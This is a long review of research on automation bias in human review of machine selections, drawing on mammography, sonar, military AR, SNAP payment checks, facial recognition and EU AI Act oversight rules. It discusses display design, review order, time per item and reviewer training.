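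Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, used eye tracking to examine the drawbacks of marking images when targets are rare, as cancers are in routine mammography. They did the study because software marks the mammograms of millions of women each year, yet several large studies had found no improvement in the detection of breast cancer. Gardony and colleagues (2022), in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, cite this study and a 2012 study by Drew and colleagues among the evidence that conspicuous marks can draw attention away from other important findings or lead readers to stop searching too soon, especially when targets are rare.

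Much of this research uses simplified tasks. Direct measurements of radiologists are still scarce, although hospitals have used computer-generated marks on medical images for many years. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, January 2026) is a pilot study of which aspects of visual search such marks affect. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes set to be 80% accurate both on images with a suspicious spot and on images without one.

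### Hard outlines and soft highlights

If a conspicuous mark draws too much attention, soft highlighting might draw less. It puts a blurred glow over an area instead of a hard line around it. In 2017 Kneusel and Mozer found that people searched still images better with soft highlights than with hard ones. The strength of the glow can also show the software's confidence, and overlapping glows clutter the screen less than boxes do.

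Gardony and colleagues tried the idea in a moving virtual-reality scene with 40 soldiers. A figure in camouflage walked towards each participant, who had to decide from the pattern whether to shoot or let the figure pass. At the same time, the participant had to report any civilian who appeared in one of four windows. The approaching figure had a yellow box, a soft yellow glow or no highlight. To imitate imperfect software, the researchers also highlighted about a third of the civilians walking around the scene.

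The type of highlight made almost no difference to how well soldiers identified the figure or noticed the civilian in the window. Overall, they reported the civilian 87.5% of the time. With the box, they let the figure come to 25 metres before deciding, instead of about 27. Soldiers found the glow more frustrating than no highlight, and several said it hurt their eyes, perhaps because it flickered. With the glow, they detected the civilian 81% of the time when the civilian appeared while they were looking at the approaching figure, compared with 90% when the timing did not depend on where they were looking. This hints that the glow may have worsened the narrowing of attention.

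The result does not show that boxes are harmless. The civilian appeared in about 80% of trials, always in one of four places, and kept moving, so soldiers soon learned to watch the windows. As in Nicoll's first experiment, participants largely expected the unmarked target. The study is better evidence that a mark that works on a satellite photograph may not work on a moving figure. A team can check this by trying the mark on its own display for a few hours before ordering the software.

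The precision of a cue also matters. An arrow pointing north-east leaves the operator to search a whole sector, so in principle it should spread attention over more of the unmarked contacts than a box, which marks one spot. Warden tested a cue for general direction combined with another for exact location. The combination helped most with the augmented-reality headset, whose narrow field of view often left the target out of sight, but it also made people slightly more likely to follow the automation when it was wrong. Directional cues therefore seem most useful when people have to turn their heads, and less necessary on a desk display that shows everything at once.

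### Showing how sure the software is

A plain box looks the same whether the software's confidence was 51% or 99%. A display could show a confidence score beside each box, or vary the box's colour or thickness. Gardony and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Cunningham and colleagues in which such graded information reduced attentional narrowing in a medical detection task. Gardony and colleagues also warn that people, particularly those with little experience of charts, often misread such displays. They suggest putting the information next to a plain box rather than building it into the box itself.

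Results were less encouraging in a more recent study, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), in which people chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. Software recommended one and was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw how confident the software was in its recommendation, but this did not make them better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice.

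Cunningham's participants had to find things that the software had not marked clearly, whereas participants in the 2024 study had both vehicles in full view and had to decide whether to agree with a recommendation. A confidence display may help people spread their attention without helping them judge a particular piece of advice. Its usefulness also depends on how accurate the scores are. If contacts with a score of 0.9 turn out to be vessels only 60% of the time, the display will mislead anyone who reads the score as a 90% chance.

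Adding a score to each box tells the operator nothing about contacts just below the cutoff, because they have no box. If the software marks contacts that score 0.50 or more, one at 0.51 gets a box labelled "51%" while one at 0.49 gets no mark, although their estimated probabilities of being vessels are almost equal. Shading every contact according to its score would remove this artificial gap. With hundreds of contacts, however, the screen could fill with faint colour, and a dangerous vessel that scored 0.02 would still look like background.

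### Showing why an item was or was not selected

In this research, transparency means showing how the software reached its output. The 2024 vehicle study compared two levels of transparency. The less transparent display showed how heavily the software weighted capabilities such as fuel consumption. The more transparent one also showed how the software made its calculations, including the conditions it took into account. Participants used the recommendations more accurately with the more transparent display.

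The benefit is modest but useful. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a 2025 study from the University of Western Australia, reports an effect of 0.43 standard deviations from the team's previous experiments. The study examined whether people should be able to choose how much of this information they see, and its first experiment gave 73 students 150 missions. Letting people choose could keep the screen simple, but those who already trust a recommendation need the explanation most and have little reason to open it.

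These findings may seem to conflict with Romeo and Conti's conclusion that explanations often increase acceptance without improving accuracy. The difference may be whether people can check the explanation. A participant who sees that the software used the wrong wind speed can catch the mistake. A sentence such as "this contact resembles known vessels" sounds reasonable but gives the operator nothing to check. For a selection tool, a useful explanation would point to evidence, such as the stretch of sonar recording that led to a classification or the paragraph that made a document relevant.

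Explaining why the software did not select an item is harder. The vehicle experiments did not test such explanations because they always showed both options. A display could let the officer point to any unmarked contact and read "too slow: below the two-knot limit", but the officer would first have to wonder about that contact. A standing notice listing what the tool does not look for would reach people who have no particular contact in mind. In the seabed study, participants learned before each session that the software looked for only one of the three types of object.

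### Marks on request

Another option is to hide the software's marks at first. The reader searches the plain image, then presses a button to see them. This avoids drawing the reader's eyes to one spot at the start, but a reader who feels sure or is in a hurry may never press the button.

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, a 2022 study, tested three ways of showing software's marks on mammograms. Participants saw the marks with the image from the start, could choose to see them after a first reading, or always saw them after a first reading and then confirmed or changed their answer. The third arrangement led to the fewest missed cancers overall, without adding false alarms. However, under this arrangement participants missed 11% of the cancers that the software had marked correctly, compared with 6% when the marks appeared from the start. Perhaps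 some were reluctant to change an answer they had already given.

A button that briefly hides the software's marks has little downside and lets an operator compare the raw picture with the marked one. It can't be the only safeguard, because an operator absorbed in the marked contacts may not think to press it.

### Keeping unselected items visible

People can still overlook an unselected contact that stays on the screen. Eye-tracking researchers distinguish search errors, in which a person never looks at the target, from recognition errors, in which the person looks at it briefly and moves on. Drawing the person's eyes to the target addresses a search error, but a recognition error requires a clearer image or more time.

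In *Errors in Visual Search*, Li, Wolfe and Hulleman followed up their 2024 online experiments, in which they had highlighted every item on a display, relevant or not. In the first new experiment, 20 students looked for a T among Ls on a noisy background, with 24 letters in each display. Sometimes a yellow square surrounded every letter. The squares didn't show which letter was the T, but students missed fewer of the faintest Ts with the squares than without them. The squares made little difference for easily visible Ts, which students rarely missed anyway.

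The eye movements suggest that the squares helped by bringing the students' eyes closer to the letters, so they were less likely to pass over a faint one altogether. The students had looked at most of the faint Ts they still missed, but had looked away too quickly. Two other aids in the earlier work, a yellow dot that appeared at random positions and a window that moved over the display in a spiral, did not help. Showing people where the items are therefore seems more effective than reminding them to look around. The squares sometimes slowed the search, notably in the online version and for clearly visible targets in the second eye-tracking experiment.

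This suggests putting a thin grey outline around every detection on a sonar display and a brighter one around those the software selects. The evidence is indirect. Li and colleagues put identical squares around all the letters, so they did not test whether people would still look at grey outlines with bright ones nearby. They also knew where every letter was, whereas a tracker cannot outline a trace too faint for it to detect, so the raw echoes need to remain visible underneath the outlines.

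A display has room for only so many unselected items. An officer can scan 40 outlined contacts, but a lawyer can't scan 9,000 unselected documents. A document tool could instead show how many documents it has set aside, group them by the reason for exclusion, and let the lawyer open any of them. The lawyer could then learn, without opening any, that 1,200 of them are scanned pages the software couldn't read. Within a document, highlighted search terms, like boxes on a scan, could lead a reviewer to read only the highlighted lines and miss an important sentence elsewhere.

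### How reliability changes the balance

In a 2003 experiment described in the University of Cincinnati's *The Hard Work of Vigilance Can Improve on Cue*, participants watched a simulated air traffic display for 40 minutes, looking for pairs of planes on a collision course. Three groups heard the word "look" as a warning. The researchers told one group that a dangerous pair would follow every warning, another that one would follow 80% of warnings, and the third that one would follow 40%. A fourth group heard no warnings.

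All the groups performed about equally well at first. Performance stayed high in the group with perfect warnings and declined considerably in the group with none. By the end, the 100% group performed best, followed by the 80%, 40% and no-warning groups. Blood flow to the brain fell more in the groups with less reliable warnings, and most in the group with none. Joel Warm, one of the researchers, concluded that operational systems must be highly reliable or they may offer no real benefit, even though some cueing might seem better than none. The cues did not indicate a location, so the study provides little evidence about attention to unmarked parts of a screen.

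More reliable cues can help people find marked targets but make unmarked ones easier to miss. Yeh and Wickens compared cues that were 100% and 75% reliable. When a marked object and an unexpected target appeared together, people noticed the unexpected target more often with the 75% reliable cues. People who know that the cues are sometimes wrong presumably keep looking around. This is a reason to retest how well people notice unmarked items after a software upgrade, but not to make the software worse on purpose, since its errors cause problems of their own.

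The kind of error also affects performance. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) had 140 people look for tanks in pictures of grassland, with icons marking the tanks. The icons were right between 25% and 100% of the time. For one group the errors were tanks without icons, and for the other they were icons above houses. Icons above houses hurt performance more. Errors also did more harm when the marked object was far away and hard to make out. People's ratings of trust and workload reflected these effects only weakly, so a team can't rely on users to report that the marks are hurting their work.

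Monfort and colleagues explain that a tank without an icon looks just as it would without the software, whereas a false icon is a distraction. They cite a 2011 study in which people searched better with a system that missed as many as 70% of targets than with no aid. This seems to contradict the work on narrowing, but people were looking for the tanks, had no time limit, and had learned in training how unreliable the icons could be. Missing marks may do little harm under those conditions, but they are more dangerous when the unmarked item is of a kind that nobody has thought to look for.

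An invented example shows how the gains and losses combine. Operators have to find 100 vessels, and the software marks 90 of them. Without marks, operators find 80% of all vessels. With marks, they find 95% of the marked vessels but only 50% of the unmarked ones.

| Average number missed | Of the 90 the software marks | Of the 10 it omits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display without marks | 18 | 2 | 20 |
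| Display with marks | 4.5 | 5 | 9.5 |

Marks halve the total number of misses. This advantage would shrink if the software's recall were lower and everything else stayed the same, and it would disappear if the software marked fewer than two-thirds of the vessels. With the figures in the table, marks would also do more harm than good if missing an omitted vessel were more than 4.5 times as serious as missing a marked one.

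A tracker trained on common traffic will mark the fishing boats but can easily miss the one craft built to avoid detection. The 50% is the least certain figure in the example, and Yeh and Wickens's results suggest that it would fall as the marks became more reliable. The team would have to measure it on its own display.

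## Arranging the order, routing and pace of review

Whoever organises a review decides which items reach a person, whether that person judges them before or after seeing the machine's selection, and how much time each judgement gets. In the invented collection of 10,000 items, the machine selected 1,000 and omitted 10 of the 100 relevant ones. Four common arrangements give people very different chances of finding those 10:

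| Arrangement | Items a person reads | Omitted items the person could find |
|---|---|---|
| Selected items only | 1,000 | None |
| Everything, with selections marked | 10,000 | All 10 |
| Everything, with selections revealed after a first judgement | 10,000, some of them twice | All 10 |
| Selected items plus a random 5% of the rest | 1,450 | 0.5 on average |

Reviewers who see everything could find all 10 omitted items, but marks draw their attention to the others. Asking for a first judgement is meant to counter this. The random 5% is mainly for estimating how many items the machine omits. It will usually contain one omitted item or none, so finding several would suggest that the machine omits far more than the team thought. Reviewers shouldn't know which items were randomly chosen, because they would expect those to be irrelevant.

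### Judging before seeing the selection

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the effect of answering before seeing software's output in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Software scored every finding and flagged those at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and flags from the start. The other eight answered first, then saw the software's output and could change their answers.

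Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing the flags. They reported 7% and 8% of the unflagged findings, respectively, a difference that chance could easily explain. The two groups also missed almost the same share of actual findings (16% and 17%). Answering first made radiologists less willing to accept a flag, whether it was right or wrong, but did little to help them find what the software had not flagged.

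Answering before seeing the flags may have helped a little near the cutoff. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 20% of findings that scored just below the 60% cutoff and 48% of those just above it. Those who answered first reported 25% and 40%, so the flag made less difference to them.

Answering first did not measurably slow the work. The median time per image was 152 seconds with a first answer and 139 without, while the averages were 189 and 191. But the radiologists who answered first then made little use of the software, changing only 70 of their 10,560 answers. In 47 cases they added a finding that the software had flagged, and in 18 they withdrew a finding that it had not flagged. A reviewer may correctly find an item that the machine missed, then drop it on seeing that the machine did not select it. Keeping the first answer on record and sending withdrawals to a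 colleague would guard against this.

Other experiments have had mixed results on how much it helps people to answer first. Of three earlier ones that Fogliato and colleagues cite, one found marginally better predictions, one found no effect, and one found that people relied less on wrong advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three techniques for making people think before they accepted advice failed to reduce bias, particularly among people who tend not to enjoy effortful thinking. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five specialists made a diagnosis first but then agreed closely with the AI, unlike the veterinary radiologists, who rarely changed their minds. Perhaps the AI's evidence was more persuasive than a percentage. The comparison group was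 three specialists and three trainees, so the study can't show that the order made the difference.

People may also dislike the extra step. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users often found the techniques that most reduced overreliance frustrating or cumbersome. A reviewer can follow the procedure without judging the item by entering any answer just to see the machine's result.

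The machine should also make its selection without seeing the person's answer. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial from 2025, doctors who used a language model for a second opinion pasted in their own answers along with the case. A model that has read the doctor's answer may be biased towards it, in which case agreement between them is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

Having reviewers record their own answer before they see the machine's adds little work only if they would have read the item anyway, as both groups of veterinary radiologists did. If a law firm's reviewers now read 1,000 documents selected from 10,000, judging all of them would take about ten times as many hours. The firm could instead hide the machine's labels on a random share of the documents its reviewers already read. This would show how they judge without help, but it would not uncover relevant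 documents that the machine left out.

### Alerts after a first reading

Breast-screening programmes often have two radiologists read every examination, so software can act as a late check without giving them more examinations to read. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues studied 461,818 women at 12 German sites in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025). The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal before anyone read them. It also tagged about 1.5% as highly suspicious, but alerted a radiologist only after that radiologist had judged the examination normal. The alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

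For 260,739 of the women, at least one radiologist used the software. These radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. Radiologists chose when to use the software, and some used it mainly for examinations tagged as normal. The adjustment was meant to correct for this, but the result is still weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide.

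Radiologists using the software also found 20 cancers in about 155,000 examinations it had tagged as normal. Where neither radiologist used the software, they found 25 in about 107,000 such examinations, nearly twice the rate. The tags may have made radiologists look less carefully. Those using the software spent a median of 16 seconds on a normal-tagged examination, 30 seconds on one with no tag and 99 seconds on one the software considered highly suspicious. However, the numbers of cancers are small and the examinations were not randomly assigned, so the difference in rates may not be due to the tags.

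Eisemann and colleagues also modelled what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. The number of readings would have fallen by more than half, while the gain in cancer detection would have fallen only from 17.6% to 16.7%. This is a weaker argument for hiding those examinations than it seems, because the model could subtract only cancers that somebody had found. If the software tagged a cancer as normal and a hurried radiologist also missed it, it would be found only in later years.

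Another arrangement withholds the software's results until the radiologists have finished, so that the results can't influence the first two readings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, that added AI as a third reader. Examinations above a set risk score went to a meeting for a joint decision, even if neither radiologist had found anything suspicious.

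### The Swedish mammography trial

The main field evidence comes from a randomised trial in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published its results in The Lancet in January 2026. The researchers assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every examination, or to AI-supported screening. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's 2023 interim report, describe the procedure. Software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of examinations would receive each score:

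| Risk score | Number of radiologists | Marks on suspicious areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | None |
| 8–9 | One | Available after a first look |
| 10 | Two | Available after a first look |

Radiologists could see the software's risk score throughout. They were told to call back women whose examinations it ranked in the riskiest 1%, unless it was obviously wrong. Among the first 80,000 women, the new procedure reduced the number of readings by 44.3%.

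AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are the trial's main evidence of what screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 1.76 in the standard group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI support to 18% more, which narrowly met the trial's requirement that AI support not raise the rate by more than 20%.

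The published rates imply that AI-supported screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard screening about 5.0. The higher detection percentage therefore comes mostly from finding more cancers at screening, and much less from a drop in interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. The trial gives good evidence that radiologists can do far fewer readings without finding fewer cancers, but it does not show how many harmful misses AI support prevents.

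A radiologist still read every examination in the AI-supported group, including those with a score of 1. The software determined only whether a second radiologist would read it too. The results therefore don't carry over to a system that hides unselected items. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. A system that showed radiologists only those examinations would have hidden the other 10–13% of those cancers. The trial also combined fewer second readings with marks, visible scores and callback instructions, so a clinic that adopted only one of these could not count on the same result.

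Cancer screening programmes can eventually count many of their misses, because doctors diagnose the missed cancers later. A law firm has no such follow-up for unselected documents, so it has to check some of them itself.

### Checking the cases the software did not flag

A review team can check the software's selections first and then spend its remaining time on the rest. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated this for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. From October 2027, states must pay part of the benefits if their payment errors reach 6% of the total, and many are looking for ways to catch mistakes before payment.

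The November 2026 study is a simulation based on past payment records, with no real AI system or reviewers. It assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors that leave some trace in a case file, and that 80% of its flags are right. Checking a flag takes a reviewer five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time. A search through one part of an unflagged case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. The study counts how many of the 27 states and districts that start at or above 6% could get below it:

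| Errors with a trace that AI flags | Checking flags only | Checking flags, then unflagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 25 |
| 80% | 19 | 26 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 |

When AI detection falls from 80% to 60%, checking only the flags fails in two more places and the combined review fails in one more. If reviewers check only flags, six places stay above the limit even with perfect detection, because a job that an applicant never mentioned may leave no trace in the file. Flags still save a lot of work. Reviewers who search cases in order of risk, without flags, get 25 places below the limit, but this takes about seven times as much work as the combined review at the median.

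In the combined review, reviewers check only the flags in each case, so any error that the AI missed stays there. When Chohlas-Wood let reviewers also search the unflagged parts of flagged cases, and work through all cases in order of risk, all 27 places got below the limit, though usually at a higher cost.

Reviewers in the simulation search unflagged cases in order of estimated risk, which should find more errors per hour than a random search. But reviewers can't directly tell from these errors how many remain in the cases they never reach. As a separate safeguard, each state audits a random sample of SNAP cases every month. A team without such audits should reserve some of its time for random checks.

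These results are probably optimistic. The simulated reviewers never tire or become complacent, and the study uses hindsight to pick the most effective parts of a case to check. A state at 5.9% also counts as a success, although many wrong payments remain. The comparison between the two procedures is more useful than the exact counts.

Software can also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong and leave those cases to a person. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, in which the clinician misses a condition the patient has. Perhaps some clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A display should therefore distinguish "not assessed" from "nothing found".

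### Seconds per item

Two reviewers working one eight-hour shift have 57,600 seconds between them, or 57.6 seconds per item if they must review 1,000 selections and one person checks each. An hour of breaks for each reviewer lowers this to 50.4 seconds. Without breaks, adding the 450 random items would leave 39.7 seconds per item, and having both reviewers check each of the 1,000 selections instead would leave 28.8 seconds per check. A manager who sets the number of items, the staff and the deadline therefore also sets the time per item, perhaps without calculating it.

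Whether reviewers have enough time depends on what they have to do. To check a selection, a reviewer needs a specific question to answer, the original evidence, and something to compare it with besides the machine's own output. The reviewer must also be free to answer "no" or "can't tell". Suppose it takes 15 seconds to open a sonar recording, 45 to listen to it, 20 to compare it with another sensor and 10 to note a reason. Each check then takes 90 seconds, so 1,000 checks take 25 hours. Two reviewers with 16 hours between them can properly check only 640 items.

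The manager can add staff, extend the deadline or raise the software's cutoff so that it selects fewer items, though a higher cutoff will probably omit more relevant items. If the manager does nothing, the reviewers will have to save time themselves, most likely by skipping the comparison. The same calculation applies to officers who approve proposed military targets.

Better tools can speed up checks, but software explanations help only in some cases. *AI Watchdog* cites research with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out.

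A quota based on average reading time would put the most pressure on the cases that need the most time. In the German study, the median reading time for highly suspicious examinations was six times that for examinations tagged as normal. It would be safer to let reviewers set difficult items aside for later, without counting the delay against them.

Review can get faster without becoming less accurate. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study, AI assistance cut the average reading time from 179 to 136 seconds, while the share of aneurysms that readers found rose from 88% to 97%. A hospital can use the 43 seconds saved to read more scans or to examine the parts of each scan that the software did not mark.

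Pace can also change gradually after a tool arrives. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) tracked over 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs while a hospital system introduced AI. Each radiologist came to read nearly twice as many scans per month, while the time to diagnosis stayed about the same. Radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but only 12% by the second year. They agreed with 97% of its negative results. The drop in rejections could mean that the AI improved, that radiologists learned when to trust it, or that they checked less. Patient deaths did not change, which is reassuring, but radiologists could have missed more clots without a detectable change in deaths.

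A fixed pace of review works badly when the workload can rise suddenly. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose that a submarine's cyber-defence software estimate the crew's workload from the boat's depth, the number of nearby contacts and similar data. At busy times, the software would handle more of the minor alerts without showing them to the operator. To prevent complacency, it would regularly make the operator review a sample, and it would keep every hidden alert for a later audit. The proposal is untested. Its central claim is that such data can predict how well people review, which Conklin and colleagues call a hypothesis.

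### Article 14 and facial-recognition matches

European law will soon require some of these precautions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include some used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Developers must also give them what they need to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names.

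Making reviewers aware of automation bias is unlikely to be enough, since learning about it did not reduce omission errors in the 2000 experiment by Skitka and colleagues. Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many of a system's mistakes the overseers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments. An experiment is needed to show whether reviewers notice when they should press a stop button, because a checklist can only confirm that the button exists.

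These duties do not apply yet. As the National Law Review reports, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists the same dates.

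Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as identifying people by their faces in camera images. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. A recital to the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the person operating the system to be one of the two. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

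Facial-recognition software often returns a candidate list, the faces in a database that most resemble the person in a photograph. Suppose an agency runs 1,000 searches and gets 20 candidates each time, with the following invented error rates. The person is in the database in 600 searches, and the software lists them in 540 of those and omits them in 60. When the right person is on the list, a reviewer picks them 80% of the time, picks someone else 5% of the time and otherwise reports no match. When the right person is not on the list, the reviewer still picks someone 10% of the time. A second reviewer who works separately confirms 90% of right matches and 20% of wrong ones. A second reviewer who knows the first one's answer confirms 98% of right matches and 70% of wrong ones.

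| | Right matches | Wrong matches | Share of matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 432 | 73 | 14% |
| Two reviewers, working separately | 389 | 15 | 4% |
| Two reviewers, the second knowing the first answer | 423 | 51 | 11% |

A second reviewer who works separately removes most of the wrong matches, but also removes 43 right ones. Knowing the first reviewer's answer eliminates most of this protection. An agency should therefore give the second reviewer the whole list in a different order, without the software's scores or the first reviewer's choice. At 57.6 seconds per list, a reviewer has less than three seconds for each of the 20 faces, so the agency also has to allow enough time to compare them properly.

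The second reviewer cannot identify the 60 people the software left off the lists. With one reviewer, 495 searches end without a match, but in 135 of them (27%) the person is in the database. The record of a search without a match should therefore read "not identified from this list" rather than "not in the database".

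## Training reviewers and keeping their skills

An officer who works with a tracker has to know how it fails, keep up the habit of checking it, and remain able to do the job without it. Being good at one of these doesn't guarantee the others. One officer can explain that the tracker drops anything slower than two knots but never looks for slow vessels. Another searches the raw display on every watch but no longer recognises a faint fishing boat. The three aims need different training and different tests:

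| Aim | Training that serves it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing how the machine fails | A briefing with real examples of omitted items and wrong selections | Operators predict which of 20 contacts the machine will omit |
| Keeping the habit of checking | Practice with unannounced failures, and short periods of manual work | A log shows what operators look at when the machine reports nothing |
| Keeping the unaided skill | Regular work without the machine, with the right answers afterwards | Operators do the task with the machine switched off |

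A briefing alone may not be enough, though a busy team will be tempted to stop there because it takes the least time of these options. In the 2000 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, people who had learned about automation bias missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

### Practising with an aid that fails

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's 2008 experiment, which logged how people checked an aid's diagnoses, also tested whether people check more after seeing the aid fail. It simulated a spacecraft's life-support system, which controlled cabin conditions such as oxygen and pressure. When something broke, the aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair, which participants could check against readings such as tank levels and gas flows. The researchers told everyone that the aid could fail, but only one group saw it give wrong diagnoses during practice. That group then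 checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but it did not check the system more when the aid reported no fault.

A companion experiment, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), used missed faults instead. Engineering students first spent four hours learning to find faults by hand. On another day they practised with the aid and then worked with it for 100 minutes. All were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten practice faults. In the test that followed, it missed two faults and, at the very end, misdiagnosed one.

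| Result | Only told about failures | Also met missed faults in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Students who overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

Practice with missed faults greatly reduced omission errors the first time the aid missed something. By the second time, the students who had only heard a warning did almost as well, presumably because the first miss had taught them the same lesson. The training seems to let people learn that lesson where a missed fault does no damage. These results come from only about ten students per group.

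Commission errors did not fall. About three-quarters of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who recognized that it was wrong had opened 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. But a fifth of the students who followed it had opened every reading they needed to refute it, so they needed practice in interpreting the readings.

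This means practice with a selection tool's wrong selections probably won't teach people to look for items it omits. Trainees need to work through cases where the tool leaves something out, and then learn what it was. Trainers shouldn't announce these cases beforehand, because a trainee who knows that a vessel is missing will look for it. Bahner and colleagues ran the test on the same day as the practice, so their experiment can't show whether the benefit lasts for a month.

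### Giving the task back for a while

Another way to restore checking is to briefly return the task to the operator during normal work. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tried this in three half-hour sessions of a flight simulation much like the one in the 1993 complacency study. Automation handled the engine gauges and sometimes failed. Partway through the second session, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes. In another group, only participants who had been catching too few failures took over. A third group left the gauges to the automation throughout.

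All groups noticed few failures during the first 40 minutes. Two groups then took over the gauges manually for ten minutes, and both caught significantly more failures afterward, even though the gauges were automatic again. Ten minutes is little time to spend for that improvement. But the experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so it doesn't show whether to schedule a manual period every hour or every week.

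Later researchers built adaptive automation, systems that move work between person and machine as conditions change. The trigger can be an event, a drop in the operator's performance, or a bodily measure such as brain activity. A performance trigger has a weakness here, because the software can't register that an officer has missed a vessel if it failed to detect the vessel too.

*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) tested a system that monitored air traffic controllers' brain activity and eye movements and handed some tasks back when their vigilance fell. Fourteen professional controllers supervised highly automated traffic, once with this system and once with the automation fixed at its highest level. Vigilance declined over long automated periods, and the controllers stayed more involved when the system could hand work back.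 Their performance and their own ratings agreed with the physiological measures. However, the experiment compared this system only with constant high automation. A timer that returned some of the work every 20 minutes might have done as well without requiring controllers to wear electrodes.

The hard part of manual practice is choosing when to do it. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control*, a 2009 book chapter, describes the goal as keeping the operator's workload within a proper range, since too little work can be as dangerous as too much. Manual practice therefore fits best in quiet periods. But people are most likely to neglect to monitor automation when other tasks compete for their attention, so the officers who most need practice may have little time for it.

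Suppose 24 contacts are on the display and classifying one by hand takes 40 seconds. Classifying them all would take 16 minutes, so a ten-minute manual period would end with some contacts unexamined. If the officer instead took over one sector with eight contacts, classifying them would take a little over five minutes. The tracker can keep running, hidden from the officer, so that a colleague can step in if the officer misses something and both can compare the results afterwards.

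Tired people also find it harder to change tasks. Hinss, Brock and Roy (2022), in *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, review experiments in which one to three hours of work increased the delays and errors that come with switching. Cues and time to prepare reduced these effects. It would be sensible to give reviewers a minute's warning before a handover and let them refuse the handover. These measures don't help when the tracker breaks down on a busy night, so it would be good to rehearse that case in a simulator.

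### Why people miss rare items

In manual practice, as in any search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without automation. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered pictures for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Among the 9,000 unselected items in the earlier example, only one in 900 is relevant.

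Two changes seem to explain why people miss more targets when targets are rare. They give up each search sooner, and they demand stronger evidence before reporting a target. The second change is partly reasonable, because a doubtful shape is less likely to be a target when targets are rare, but it becomes dangerous when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. Some misses are also slips from answering too fast. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that the increase in misses largely disappeared in a simple search when people could correct their last answer. Later work with harder images found that correction was not enough, though a button for going back is still worth having.

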